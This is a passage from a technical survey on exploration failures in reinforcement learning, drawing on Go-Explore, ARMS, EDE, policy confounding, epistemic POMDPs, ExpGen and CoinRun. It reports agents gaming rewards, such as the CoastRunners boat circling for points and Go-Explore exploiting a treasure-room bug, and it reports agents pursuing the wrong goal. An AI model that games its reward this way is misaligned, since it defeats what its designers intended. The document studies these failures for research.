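| Source of the intrinsic reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
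|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Forecast error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |

When noise was added, inverse-dynamics curiosity went from nearly the best method to the worst. Learning progress lost the least, but its 6-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because Hou and colleagues ran each method five times and the learning-progress results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. In the version without noise, the ensemble covered about 15 points more than learning progress, so a designer who knows that an environment contains no noise might sensibly do without protection against it.

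The method also takes extra computation because it needs a second network. Hou and colleagues say it needs about as much computation as the variance method and less than an ensemble, but they give no running times. The variance method's poor results in their table should also be read with caution, because they tested it as a rival to their own method, and its inventors had found that its performance depends heavily on its settings.

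### When standing still is the best nearby choice

Noise traps curious agents by giving them too much to explore, but in the Atari game Pitfall, agents often find too few rewards to learn from. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note in *Go-Explore* that the game has only 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms, while many actions bring small penalties. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents end up standing still or moving back and forth near the start.

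A made-up example shows why. Suppose reaching a treasure worth 1,000 points takes twenty correct two-way choices in a row, and each attempt incurs an average of 10 points in penalties. An agent that chooses at random almost never succeeds, so it scores about −10 per attempt on average. Standing still scores 0. If the agent improves until it gets each choice right 75% of the time, it succeeds in only 0.3% of attempts and still averages about −7. It has to get about 79% of the choices right before trying scores better than standing still. If a learner changes its policy in small steps, almost every step away from standing still lowers its score, so it stops trying long before it could become good enough.

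Ecoffet and colleagues call a reward sparse if an agent must take a long and exact series of actions between one reward and the next, and deceptive if the feedback points away from the goal. Designers can easily make a sparse reward deceptive by accident. If a rescue robot is rewarded only for finding survivors, it may search for a long time without learning anything. If its designers also penalize damage to the robot, it first learns that moving loses it points, because early exploration is much more likely to end in a collision than a rescue.

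Intrinsic reward encourages an agent to leave its starting point, and it helped in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, where a player may need hundreds of exact actions between rewards. The best methods with intrinsic reward averaged about 11,500 points, while methods without it scored 2,500 or less. But when Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2019, no agent of either kind had scored above zero in Pitfall under the usual test conditions without a human demonstration. They suggested two causes, which they named detachment and derailment.

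Detachment means that an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start between two mazes and collect novelty rewards in the western one until it has explored half of it. By chance it then tries the eastern maze, finds plenty of novelty there and explores all of it. After that it stops exploring, even though half of the western maze is left, because it has already used up the novelty on the path there and has probably forgotten the way.

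Derailment means an agent's random actions prevent it from getting back to a promising place. Most agents explore by adding randomness to all their actions, including those on routes they already know. If a known route takes 100 exact actions and the agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it completes the route in 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of attempts. Less randomness would make the return more reliable, but the agent would also explore less once it arrived.

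### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached and returning to one of them before it starts exploring. The archive initially contains only the start of the game, and the algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for places that it has seldom visited. Every place keeps some chance of selection.
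2. It goes back there without any random actions. In the 2019 version it simply reloads a saved state of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions from there. With a probability of 95%, each action repeats the one before, so that the character moves somewhere instead of trembling on the spot.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, together with the route to each. If it reaches a known place with a higher score, or by a shorter route with the same score, it replaces the old record.

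The program can't count every different screen image as a separate "place", or the archive would grow without limit. In the simplest version, it shrinks each image to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats images that then look the same as one place. The search uses no neural network.

The result is a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. A second phase uses the standard algorithm PPO to turn this list into a policy that can handle randomness. The agent starts near the end of a recorded route, where the last reward is only a few steps away. When it scores as well as the recorded route from that point, the starting point is moved a little earlier, and this repeats until the agent starts at the beginning of the route. The game includes random disturbances during this phase, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing the actions.

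Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, compared the finished policies with the best earlier methods on games with random disturbances:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, places defined by shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, places defined by position in the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
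| Go-Explore, defined by position, with a learned way back | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These scores, now several years old, show that the agents that stood still in Pitfall were a clear case of premature convergence. Those agents scored zero, but Go-Explore found much better behaviour under the same rules and rewards.

The scores are weaker evidence that detachment and derailment were the cause, because Go-Explore differs from its predecessors in several ways. For example, it can reload a saved state instead of playing its way back there, whereas most of the earlier methods had to cope with random disturbances throughout training. The version that learns to return to earlier states instead of reloading them still scores far more than the earlier methods. But it defines places by the character's position in the game, such as the room number and coordinates, which helps a great deal. In 2019, the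 version of Go-Explore without this knowledge visited about 22 rooms of Pitfall and found no reward. Ecoffet and colleagues attributed this to the many situations in the game that look almost identical but require different actions. By 2021 they had a program that adjusted how the images were shrunk during the run, and the version without knowledge of positions scored 6,954.

A fairer comparison comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a rival agent a novelty bonus based on the same definition of places that Go-Explore used. Go-Explore reliably found solutions within 20 million frames, while the rival found no reward in 2 billion frames. The rival earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.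 This is consistent with derailment, because a grasp requires precision and random movements spoil it. The definition of places can't explain the difference, since both agents used the same one, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the archive from the effect of returning without random actions.

The version that learns to return to earlier places can also get stuck. Its policy sometimes puts nearly all its probability on a few actions and stops making progress towards the next place on its route. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore raise the policy's temperature when the agent falls behind schedule. If the agent is n steps late, the temperature is 1 + (0.01n)². An agent that normally picks one of two actions 99% of the time picks that action about 91% of the time when it is 100 steps late and 61% when it is 300 steps late. After 1,000 late steps, the program ends the episode. This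 directly addresses loops during training, but it works only because the program has a record of which place the agent is trying to reach and how long the trip took before.

Go-Explore can also be misled in a way that other agents are not. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a busy highway with a footbridge some distance away. If the traffic is the same every time, the search will eventually find a lucky series of steps between the cars and choose it over the bridge because it is shorter. The second phase then fails because no policy can cross through the traffic safely. One remedy is to keep some of the slower routes and train on those too.

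### Agents that oscillate for small rewards

An agent can also settle on a behaviour that earns a small reward. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained groups of 8, 16 or 32 agents to move through a grid with obstacles. Each agent had a goal square and received a new one whenever it arrived. A planning program marked a path to the goal, and the agent earned 0.01 for each step onto a marked square. To make the task harder, they withheld the rewards and delivered them every 20 steps.

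A neural network then learned to fill in the gaps. It was trained to tell which of two short recordings had earned more, and it produced a reward for every step. The agents trained on these rewards and made new recordings, and the cycle repeated. They earned much more total reward than agents trained without this method, but they hardly ever reached a goal. Many had learned to step back and forth, which earned the small reward about half the time.

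Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, the agents block each other and see only a small part of what is possible. The reward network learns from recordings of this behaviour, so there is little basis for its estimates of anything else. The agents then train on the rewards it assigns and produce more of the same behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' shopping assistant gets stuck on Amazon in a similar way, but in Abboud and Gal's experiments the reward narrows along with the agents' experience.

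To test this explanation, they raised PPO's exploration coefficient, which normally sets the weight of the entropy bonus, from 0.023 to 0.35. With 32 agents that each learned independently, the number of goals reached per step rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Over a 256-step episode, the whole group went from reaching about 3 goals to about 30, or nearly one per agent. With 32 agents whose training used shared information, goals per step rose from 0.005 to 0.116, but with 8 agents trained the same way, they rose only from 0.003 to 0.005. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, the one with the median reward, so some of these differences may be due to luck in training.

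The reward is also partly responsible, because agents receive it for taking steps and not for reaching goals. Abboud and Gal observe that the total reward at the end of training may fall as exploration rises, even while the agents reach more goals. Anyone who judged the agents by reward alone might then have kept the ones that oscillate. But an agent that walks steadily along its path with nobody in the way receives 0.01 on every step, twice as much as one that steps back and forth. The oscillation is therefore at least partly a failure of exploration, since the agents could have found a behaviour that scored higher under the same reward.

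### A boat that circles for points

The best-known case of endless point-scoring looks similar but may have a different cause. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that an agent that scored highly would also race well. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It didn't finish the race, but it scored more points than human players usually did.

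Whether this is a failure of exploration depends on how the reward for circling compares with the reward for the alternatives. Suppose that circling earns 10 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so that circling forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. Suppose also that the finish line is 50 steps away, and that the boat earns nothing on the way and a bonus of 500 for finishing. The bonus is worth 500 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 303. An agent that had tried both a thousand times would still circle, because circling earns more of the reward it was given. Changing its behaviour would take a bonus above about 1,650, not more exploration. Random actions might occasionally take the boat out of the lagoon, but training would bring it back.

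More exploration can even create the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player who finishes a level spends a short time in a treasure room before moving on. A little-known bug lets the player stay there indefinitely by performing a certain series of actions, while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 2019, 57 of 100 Go-Explore searches that were given no knowledge of the game finished the first level, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. Earlier agents rarely got that far, so they had little chance to find the bug.

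Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with this by removing the routes that used the bug, not by adding more exploration, and then trained the final policies on the remaining routes. Those policies finished the first level 99.8% of the time, which suggests that they seldom, if ever, rediscovered the endless gems. These agents behaved as intended partly because they hadn't found a higher-scoring option. The bug also took up less of the search when the program was given the level number and the search was redirected towards places in the highest level reached so far.

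CoastRunners is less clearly a case like the treasure room. Scoring higher than human players doesn't prove that circling earns the most points possible. There may be a route that hits more targets and also finishes the race. To help decide, researchers could start the agent with a policy that races well and continue training it on the same reward. If the agent drifts back to circling in the lagoon, the reward favours circling, and the designers need to change the reward. If it keeps racing and earns more than the circling agent did, the original agent had failed to discover a better policy.

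By the same comparison, an agent watching the noisy television has stopped exploring too early if judged by the task's own reward. But the reward it maximizes also includes a bonus for surprise, and staying may be the right choice under that reward. Its problem is more like the boat's than that of the motionless agents in Pitfall, and the successful remedies all change what the agent is rewarded for.

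### Why failure in training need not become failure in use

The experiments show that each of these traps can stop a neural network from learning, and in several cases that removing a suspected cause helps. But they mostly measure how an agent behaves in its training environment. An agent that scores well in training is a greater risk to users than one that stands still in Pitfall, because the one that stands still scores zero throughout and nobody would release it expecting it to play well.

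Some of the traps may also disappear when training ends. A finished policy no longer receives intrinsic reward or learns, so a television can't trap it through rewards for surprise. But habits from training may remain. Ecoffet and colleagues point to videos of agents trained with novelty rewards that wander into dead ends or jump for no purpose, apparently because doing so once led them to new situations. The videos show that such habits occur, but not how much they harm performance or whether they would turn into a loop elsewhere.

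In the 2019 experiments, policies trained on routes through the first three levels of Montezuma's Revenge went on to finish about 50 levels on average. But all levels from the third onwards are nearly identical, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would perform in places that differ from those in training.

Abboud and Gal also tested their agents on 50 maps the agents had never seen. The agents generally collected reward faster than agents trained without the learned reward, and they collided less. But all of these agents had trained with the higher exploration coefficient, and the test measured reward and collisions rather than goals reached. It therefore does not show whether the agents that explored less would have done worse on an unfamiliar map than where they had trained, or just as badly.

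## Experiments that train in one setting and test in another

If two agents do equally well in training, but the one that explored more does better in an unfamiliar situation, its exploration is the most likely cause, because the training scores can't explain the difference. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) makes this comparison in a world of 25 squares.

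### A new starting square

The world is a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and must reach the goal in the top right corner, four moves away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04, including a move against the edge, which leaves the agent where it was. Episodes last at most 250 moves. In testing, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, eight moves from the same goal. The best possible return is therefore 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88 in training and 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72 in testing.

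Two learners used the same method, Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each move a in each square s. After every move, the learner updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where r is the reward, s′ is the next square, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available there, γ is 0.9 and α sets the step size. The estimates sit in a table with a separate entry for every square and move, so the learner can't mistake one square for another. The learners differed only in how they explored. One was epsilon-greedy, and the other added a UCB bonus to moves that it had seldom tried in that square. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu tried ten settings of each, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per setting, and compared the settings that did best from the new start.

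Both learners soon achieved the best possible return in training. From the new start, the UCB learner reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy learner did much worse and its results varied a lot between runs.

Agents that fail in this experiment also get stuck in loops. In testing, the learners stopped exploring and always took the move with the highest estimate. Apart from ties, such an agent makes the same move every time it is in a given square, so if it returns to a square, it repeats the same loop until the episode ends. It either reaches the goal within 24 moves, for a return of at least 1.08, or loops for 250 moves and scores −10. An agent with a perfect training score can therefore spend a whole episode in a loop just because it started in a different corner.

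Once an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 has settled on moving right along the top row, it makes any particular other move only 2.5% of the time, and most of its episodes end after a few moves, so it rarely gets near the bottom row. More randomness helped, and the best setting was ε = 0.9, the highest tested, at which nine moves in ten are random. Even then, the learner did far worse than with UCB, because random moves mostly took it back to squares it had already visited.

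The epsilon-greedy learner failed partly because of poor coverage and partly because it made poor use of the experience it had. Q-learning passes information about the goal back by one square per update, so a square far from the goal needs several well-placed visits before its estimates are useful. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu also tested Sarsa(λ), which updates the estimates along the whole path at once. With epsilon-greedy exploration, Sarsa(λ) did better from the new start than epsilon-greedy Q-learning, but it was still worse and much more variable than Q-learning with UCB.

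The ranking was similar in a 7 × 7 grid where the start stayed the same but, in testing only, a gust of wind had a 40% chance of blowing the agent two squares off course. An agent that had learned about the squares beside its usual route could recover.

### Wider exploration in video games

Most video games have far too many situations for a table. For these, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu built a method called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble, or EDE. Five predictors, which share part of one neural network, each estimate the whole range of returns that an action might bring. If the five disagree, the agent lacks experience, and more visits can settle the matter. If all five predict that the return could be anything from 0 to 10, the spread comes from the game itself and more visits won't reduce it. The agent takes the action with the largest value of

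Q(a) + φ·σ(a)

where σ(a) measures only the disagreement and φ sets the weight of the bonus. Copies of the agent play at the same time with different values of φ, so that some explore more than others.

The separation matters for the same reason as with the noisy television. The agent doesn't know which level it is in, and the same picture may lead to a high return in one level and a low return in another. When the researchers used the full spread to guide exploration, the agent did significantly worse, both in training and on new levels.

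They tested EDE on all 16 Procgen games, with the standard 200 training levels for each. Its median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, which predicts returns in the same way but explores by epsilon-greedy. This looks like the grid result on a larger scale, but EDE also did better in training, so unlike the grid experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate what exploration adds in new situations. In BigFish, where a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones, EDE scored 27.5 on the training levels and 22.1 in the test, while PPO scored 9.2 and 3.7. EDE learned the game better and kept its advantage in the test, but its generalisation gap was no smaller, since both methods lost about 5.5 points.

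Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu consider this explanation themselves. They compared seven earlier algorithms and found that, in many Procgen games, the algorithms with higher training scores also had higher test scores, with almost no gap between the two. In such games, an agent may do badly on new levels mainly because it hasn't learned the old ones well enough. If so, better exploration helps by speeding up training, and the agent has no weakness that appears only in use.

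In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, EDE and PPO did about equally well in training, scoring 7.2 and 7.1, but in the test EDE scored 1.5 and PPO 2.5. An agent with a sophisticated exploration method can therefore still do well on the 200 levels it trained on without learning to play the game in general. The result doesn't show that exploring did harm, because EDE differs from PPO in much more than exploration. In Miner, EDE did poorly even in training, scoring 1.1 to PPO's 11.7.

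The researchers also tried EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. It scored 11.7%, while Rainbow, the method they started from, scored 4.3%. They attribute the gain to exploration, although they also changed the way Rainbow represents returns, doubled the number of examples per update and stopped replaying surprising experiences more often than others. The result is evidence that exploration helps an agent learn across many worlds. But Crafter doesn't separate training worlds from test worlds, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an agent that mastered a few worlds will fail in others.

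### Habits that form after exploration ends

The grid learners kept their estimate for a square after they stopped visiting it, but a neural network can lose what it learned, because every update changes numbers that it uses in many situations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent that explored well at first can end up as if it hadn't.

In one example, Key2Door, an agent picks up a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. It always starts near the key. Early in training it wanders about, sometimes with the key and sometimes without it, so it has to take into account whether it has the key. Once it has learned the quickest route, it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. It can then choose the right action from its location alone, so its network can ignore the key without losing any reward. If a tester then puts the agent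 near the door without the key, it heads for the door anyway.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading link between location and key. Suppose Φ is the part of the situation that the network still uses, here the location. The policy confounds Φ if, for some action a,

R(Φ, a) ≠ R(do(Φ), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward after a in the situations that the policy leads to. On the right, "do" means that somebody sets the location from outside, so that the agent may or may not have the key. Opening the door earns 1 on the left side, but on the right it may earn nothing.

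Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in three small grid worlds and regularly tested them in versions that forced them off their usual route. The test scores rose at first, then fell once the agents had committed to one route, even though the training scores stayed high. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, remained optimal in both versions. It trains on a store of past experience, which still contained varied behaviour from early in training. In a maze where a colour at the start shows which of two exits is right, they cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, and DQN's test scores fell too. When the agent with the small store continued to take 10% of its actions at random, it could handle the detours again. This is good evidence that, at least in these worlds, narrow experience late in training can destroy an ability the agent already had.

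PPO kept its test performance in the coloured maze when random moves replaced 20% of its actions, but random noise wasn't enough in Key2Door. An agent already at the door needs a long run of steps away from it to get back to the key, and occasional random moves seldom produce one.

A later study by one of the three researchers revises part of this account. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, asks what number the training algorithm uses to reinforce an action. It could use Q, the return that follows the action. Most policy-gradient methods use the advantage instead, which is Q minus the average return that the agent expects at that point. Suau proves that

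A = (1 − P)·(Q − Q̄)

Among the cases that the network treats as alike, P is the share with this exact situation and action, and Q̄ is the average return of the rest. The advantage of this situation and action counts less as P increases.

Suau works this out for the last square before the door in Key2Door, for a network that looks only at the location. An agent that makes the best move half of the time has the key on 83% of its visits to this square, and one that makes the best move 90% of the time has it on 99.9%. Moving to the door with the key always has a Q of 1, so training on Q reinforces this move at full strength on every visit. Moving to the door without the key has a Q of 0, so the rare failures have no effect. As the agent improves, the advantage of the routine success falls from 0.305 to 0.006, while that of the rare failure goes from −0.695 to −0.994, so training on advantages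 strongly discourages going to the door without the key when a failure occurs.

In the same three worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well off their usual route, while those trained on Q did badly. But the agents in *Bad Habits* had also used advantages, and they failed. Suau suspects they failed because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of training data, which removes the benefit. In the new experiments, rescaling did bring the failure back. Whether narrow experience turns into a bad habit may therefore depend on a technical detail that most users never look at.

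Exploration may still have contributed to these results. In the coloured maze, the agents trained on Q settled on one route for each colour, while those trained on advantages kept using many equally good routes. The agents trained on advantages therefore also had more varied experience, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that variety from the effect of weighting rare cases more heavily.

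A more direct way to prevent such habits is to change where the agent begins. Weltevrede and colleagues (2024) do this with Explore-Go, a method that opens each training episode with a period of pure exploration and lets the agent start the task from wherever it ends up. This improved results in new environments. They also found that training on more situations can make an agent's estimates of future reward less accurate. A plausible reason is that the agent gets less practice in each situation when the same amount of training is spread over more of them. If so, the number of situations an agent has visited is a poor measure of readiness by itself, because the agent may not have learned what to do in them.

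### An agent that repeats its wrong guess

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, produced a loop that was not caused by poor exploration in training. They turned a standard image-recognition task into a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. A correct guess earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent receives −1 and has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

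After training on 10,000 pictures, the agent gave the same answer to the same picture every time. If its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that tried each label once, from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the agent that repeated its guess did worst on new ones.

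Suppose, for example, that the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The average cost per picture is then:

- **Repeating the first guess:** 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, because each failure uses up all 20 guesses.
- **Guessing at random after the first mistake:** about 0.9, because the agent may choose labels that it has already tried.
- **Eliminating labels in random order:** 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. Nine labels remain after the first mistake, and on average four of them come before the right one.

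An agent that has memorized the training pictures always guesses right the first time, so none of the three strategies incurs a penalty in training. The training scores alone therefore give no reason to prefer one strategy over another, although one incurs four times the penalty of another in use.

Ghosh and colleagues ruled out poor exploration during training as the cause by filling the agent's store of experience in advance with every possible guess for every training picture. The agent failed to explore after training, and nothing in training had rewarded it for doing so, because an agent that knows the right answer doesn't need a second guess.

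### Why the best behaviour in use may need exploration

In the guessing game, the picture determines the label. But an agent that has seen only some of the pictures can't be sure of a new picture's label, so the label is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the obstacle is the agent's limited knowledge.

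They imagine all the worlds M that fit the training data D, each with a probability P(M | D). At the start of an episode, chance picks one of these worlds and doesn't tell the agent which. The expected return of a policy π in use is then its average over all of them:

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The equation is exact if the probabilities reflect how such worlds really arise. Ordinary training instead maximizes the return in situations the agent has already encountered.

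The difference can be large. Suppose an agent can either stay, which always earns 0, or switch, which earns 1 in 99% of the possible worlds and loses 200 in the rest. Always switching is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but it earns 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step on average. Choosing at random loses half as much on average. Now suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two ways to switch. One way earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart does best to stay, even though staying isn't the best action in either world.

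Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so it has no reason to peek. If it reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly in new zoos, peeking would have worked better. Peeking is a simple kind of exploration, and the robot stopped doing it because it was trained for the highest return.

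In this kind of problem, the best policy generally has a memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which world the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to be random. For the guessing game with no limit on guesses, they prove that such a policy should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If one label has a 90% chance and the other nine split the rest equally, the agent should choose the favourite only half of the time. It then makes 2.6 wrong guesses on average, whereas an agent that always guesses the favourite never gets one picture in ten right. But with a limit of 20 guesses, the same random rule makes about 2.1 wrong guesses on average, slightly more than always guessing the favourite. Randomness keeps an agent without memory out of endless loops, but it also makes the agent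 pass over many guesses that would have been right.

An entropy bonus doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because it encourages varied actions whether or not the agent is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

They also developed a method, LEEP, that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes differences between them. The final agent gives substantial probability to any action to which at least one of the four gives high probability. In Procgen's Maze game with only 50 training levels, an ordinary PPO agent got worse at new mazes as training went on, until it did worse than the random policy it had started with, while LEEP avoided this decline.

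### Exploring during the test

When the policies in LEEP disagree, the agent acts more or less at random, which is a slow way to get around a maze. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a separate policy only to explore. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and a similar earlier image from the same episode, so it gets the most reward by going where it hasn't been. In a maze, this policy visits every place it can reach but avoids the goal, since reaching the goal would end the episode and the rewards.

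This behaviour carried over well to new levels. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% less on new mazes than on the old ones. The gap was 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. In the games Jumper and Miner, the gaps were 8.5% and 4.3% for the exploring policies, and 27.5% and 13.1% for policies trained on the task. The two kinds of policy are scored on different rewards, so their gaps are only roughly comparable. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that exploring carries over better because a route to a goal is easy to memorize but useless elsewhere, while a way of exploring has to work whatever the goal is.

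The full method, ExpGen, adds ten policies trained on the game's own reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. If not, the exploring policy takes over for a few steps and brings the agent to a new place, where the ten may agree again. This can itself create a loop, because the exploring policy may move the agent to a place where the ten agree on an action that takes it straight back. To break such loops, the exploring policy stays in control for a random number of steps.

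ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. LEEP, the best earlier method in both games, had reached 66% and 45%. Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a mixture of the game's reward and the exploration reward. With the right settings, this policy did slightly better than plain PPO in new mazes, but not as well as ExpGen. So in Maze, letting the agent explore in new levels helped more than encouraging exploration only during training.

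Memory alone didn't produce this ability. In another test, they hid the walls and the goal, so an agent had to find its way by bumping into things. An agent with memory learned to solve 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as badly as a random policy in new ones. They argue that such an agent can use its memory to work out which training maze it is in and then follow a memorized route.

EDE explores more during training, while ExpGen explores when the trained agent is used. The table gives their scores on new levels, each next to the PPO score from the same paper.

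| Game | PPO, reported with EDE | EDE | PPO, reported with ExpGen | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

ExpGen and EDE do well in almost entirely different games. Zisselman and colleagues write that every method they know of does badly in Dodgeball, and wonder whether the game needs a completely different approach. EDE, published in the same year, scored 13.3 in it. In Maze and Heist, where ExpGen did best, EDE did worse than PPO. Some of this difference is due to the underlying algorithms, since EDE builds on a family of methods that does poorly in Maze, Heist and Miner however it explores. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail in new levels for a single reason that more exploration would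 fix.

An agent that explores after it is deployed can also make mistakes that can't be undone, a risk that testing in a video game doesn't reveal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training several estimators of how good each action is and ruling out exploratory actions that all the estimators rate as bad.

### From small games to a general claim

The grid experiment is the clearest demonstration that too little exploration in training can leave an agent helpless later. It is so clear because the grid is small, but this also limits the conclusion. The grid has about 100 combinations of square and move, so a learner with a UCB bonus can try all of them many times in 1,000 episodes. No agent can do this in a game that it sees as images, let alone in an office or on the internet. In these settings, an agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to others that look different.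 The experiment can't show whether wider exploration helps with that, because its learner keeps a table of separate estimates.

Suau and colleagues designed their three worlds to bring out policy confounding and leave open how common it is in realistic settings. Suau also draws no conclusions about complex environments from the later results. But Suau and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which agents in richer environments relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to decide what to do. These cues track an agent's progress only while it follows its usual path, so policy confounding probably also occurs outside toy worlds.

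Larger tests can also mislead if they cover only a few cases. Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games chosen for their large generalisation gaps, and it beat PPO in three. When Zisselman and colleagues ran it on all 16, it did far worse than PPO in several of the others, scoring 3.2 to PPO's 24.9 in StarPilot and 0.5 to PPO's 7.4 in BossFight. The theory behind LEEP may still be right, but the method's success in the four selected games didn't carry over to the full set.

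A stronger test would train large neural networks with different amounts of exploration, stop each at the same training score, and compare how often they get stuck in loops in new levels. Researchers would test each agent twice, once as trained and once with a separate policy that takes over when the agent is unsure. If more exploration in training reduced looping in both tests, the main problem would be too little coverage in training. If the loops disappeared only with the second policy, the agents would mainly lack a way to explore after training, which more exploration in training would not provide.

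## Skilled agents that fail where training never took them

The learners' failure in the 5 × 5 grid was easy to see because they looped until the episode ended. A gap in coverage can also produce an agent that acts skilfully in a new situation but still gets the wrong result. The clearest cases are the video game CoinRun and the board game Go, and exploration plays a very different part in each.

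### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers saw the same behaviour in all ten training runs, each from a different random start.

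In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly more often than a crude program that moved or jumped to the right at random, which got it 55.50% of the time because the coin often lies in the way. Some of the trained agent's 3.6-point advantage may come from surviving more enemies. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with an agent for which the coin is invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often, so they may have been weakly drawn to it.

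They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post, presented an early version of this result. One commenter read its graph as showing that the failure rate fell to a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins rose. These two rates can't be added together, because the researchers counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and missed coins on levels where the coin had moved.

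The designer doesn't have to train the agent on every coin position, either. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

### Why more exploring would not have helped

The grid learner could have found the missing squares by itself, but more exploration would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Even if it had searched every corner of every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would have predicted practically the same rewards, with nothing along the way and 10 points at the far right. An observer who started with even odds on the two explanations would still have even odds after the 200 million steps of training, or after a thousand times as many. The decoys that Slivkins and colleagues describe survive because the learner keeps to one policy when a different one would expose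 them, whereas no policy in CoinRun can reveal the wrong goal as long as the coin stays in the same place.

More exploration might still change what the network learns, for instance by showing it more varied views of each level. But the rewards would give it no reason to prefer the coin.

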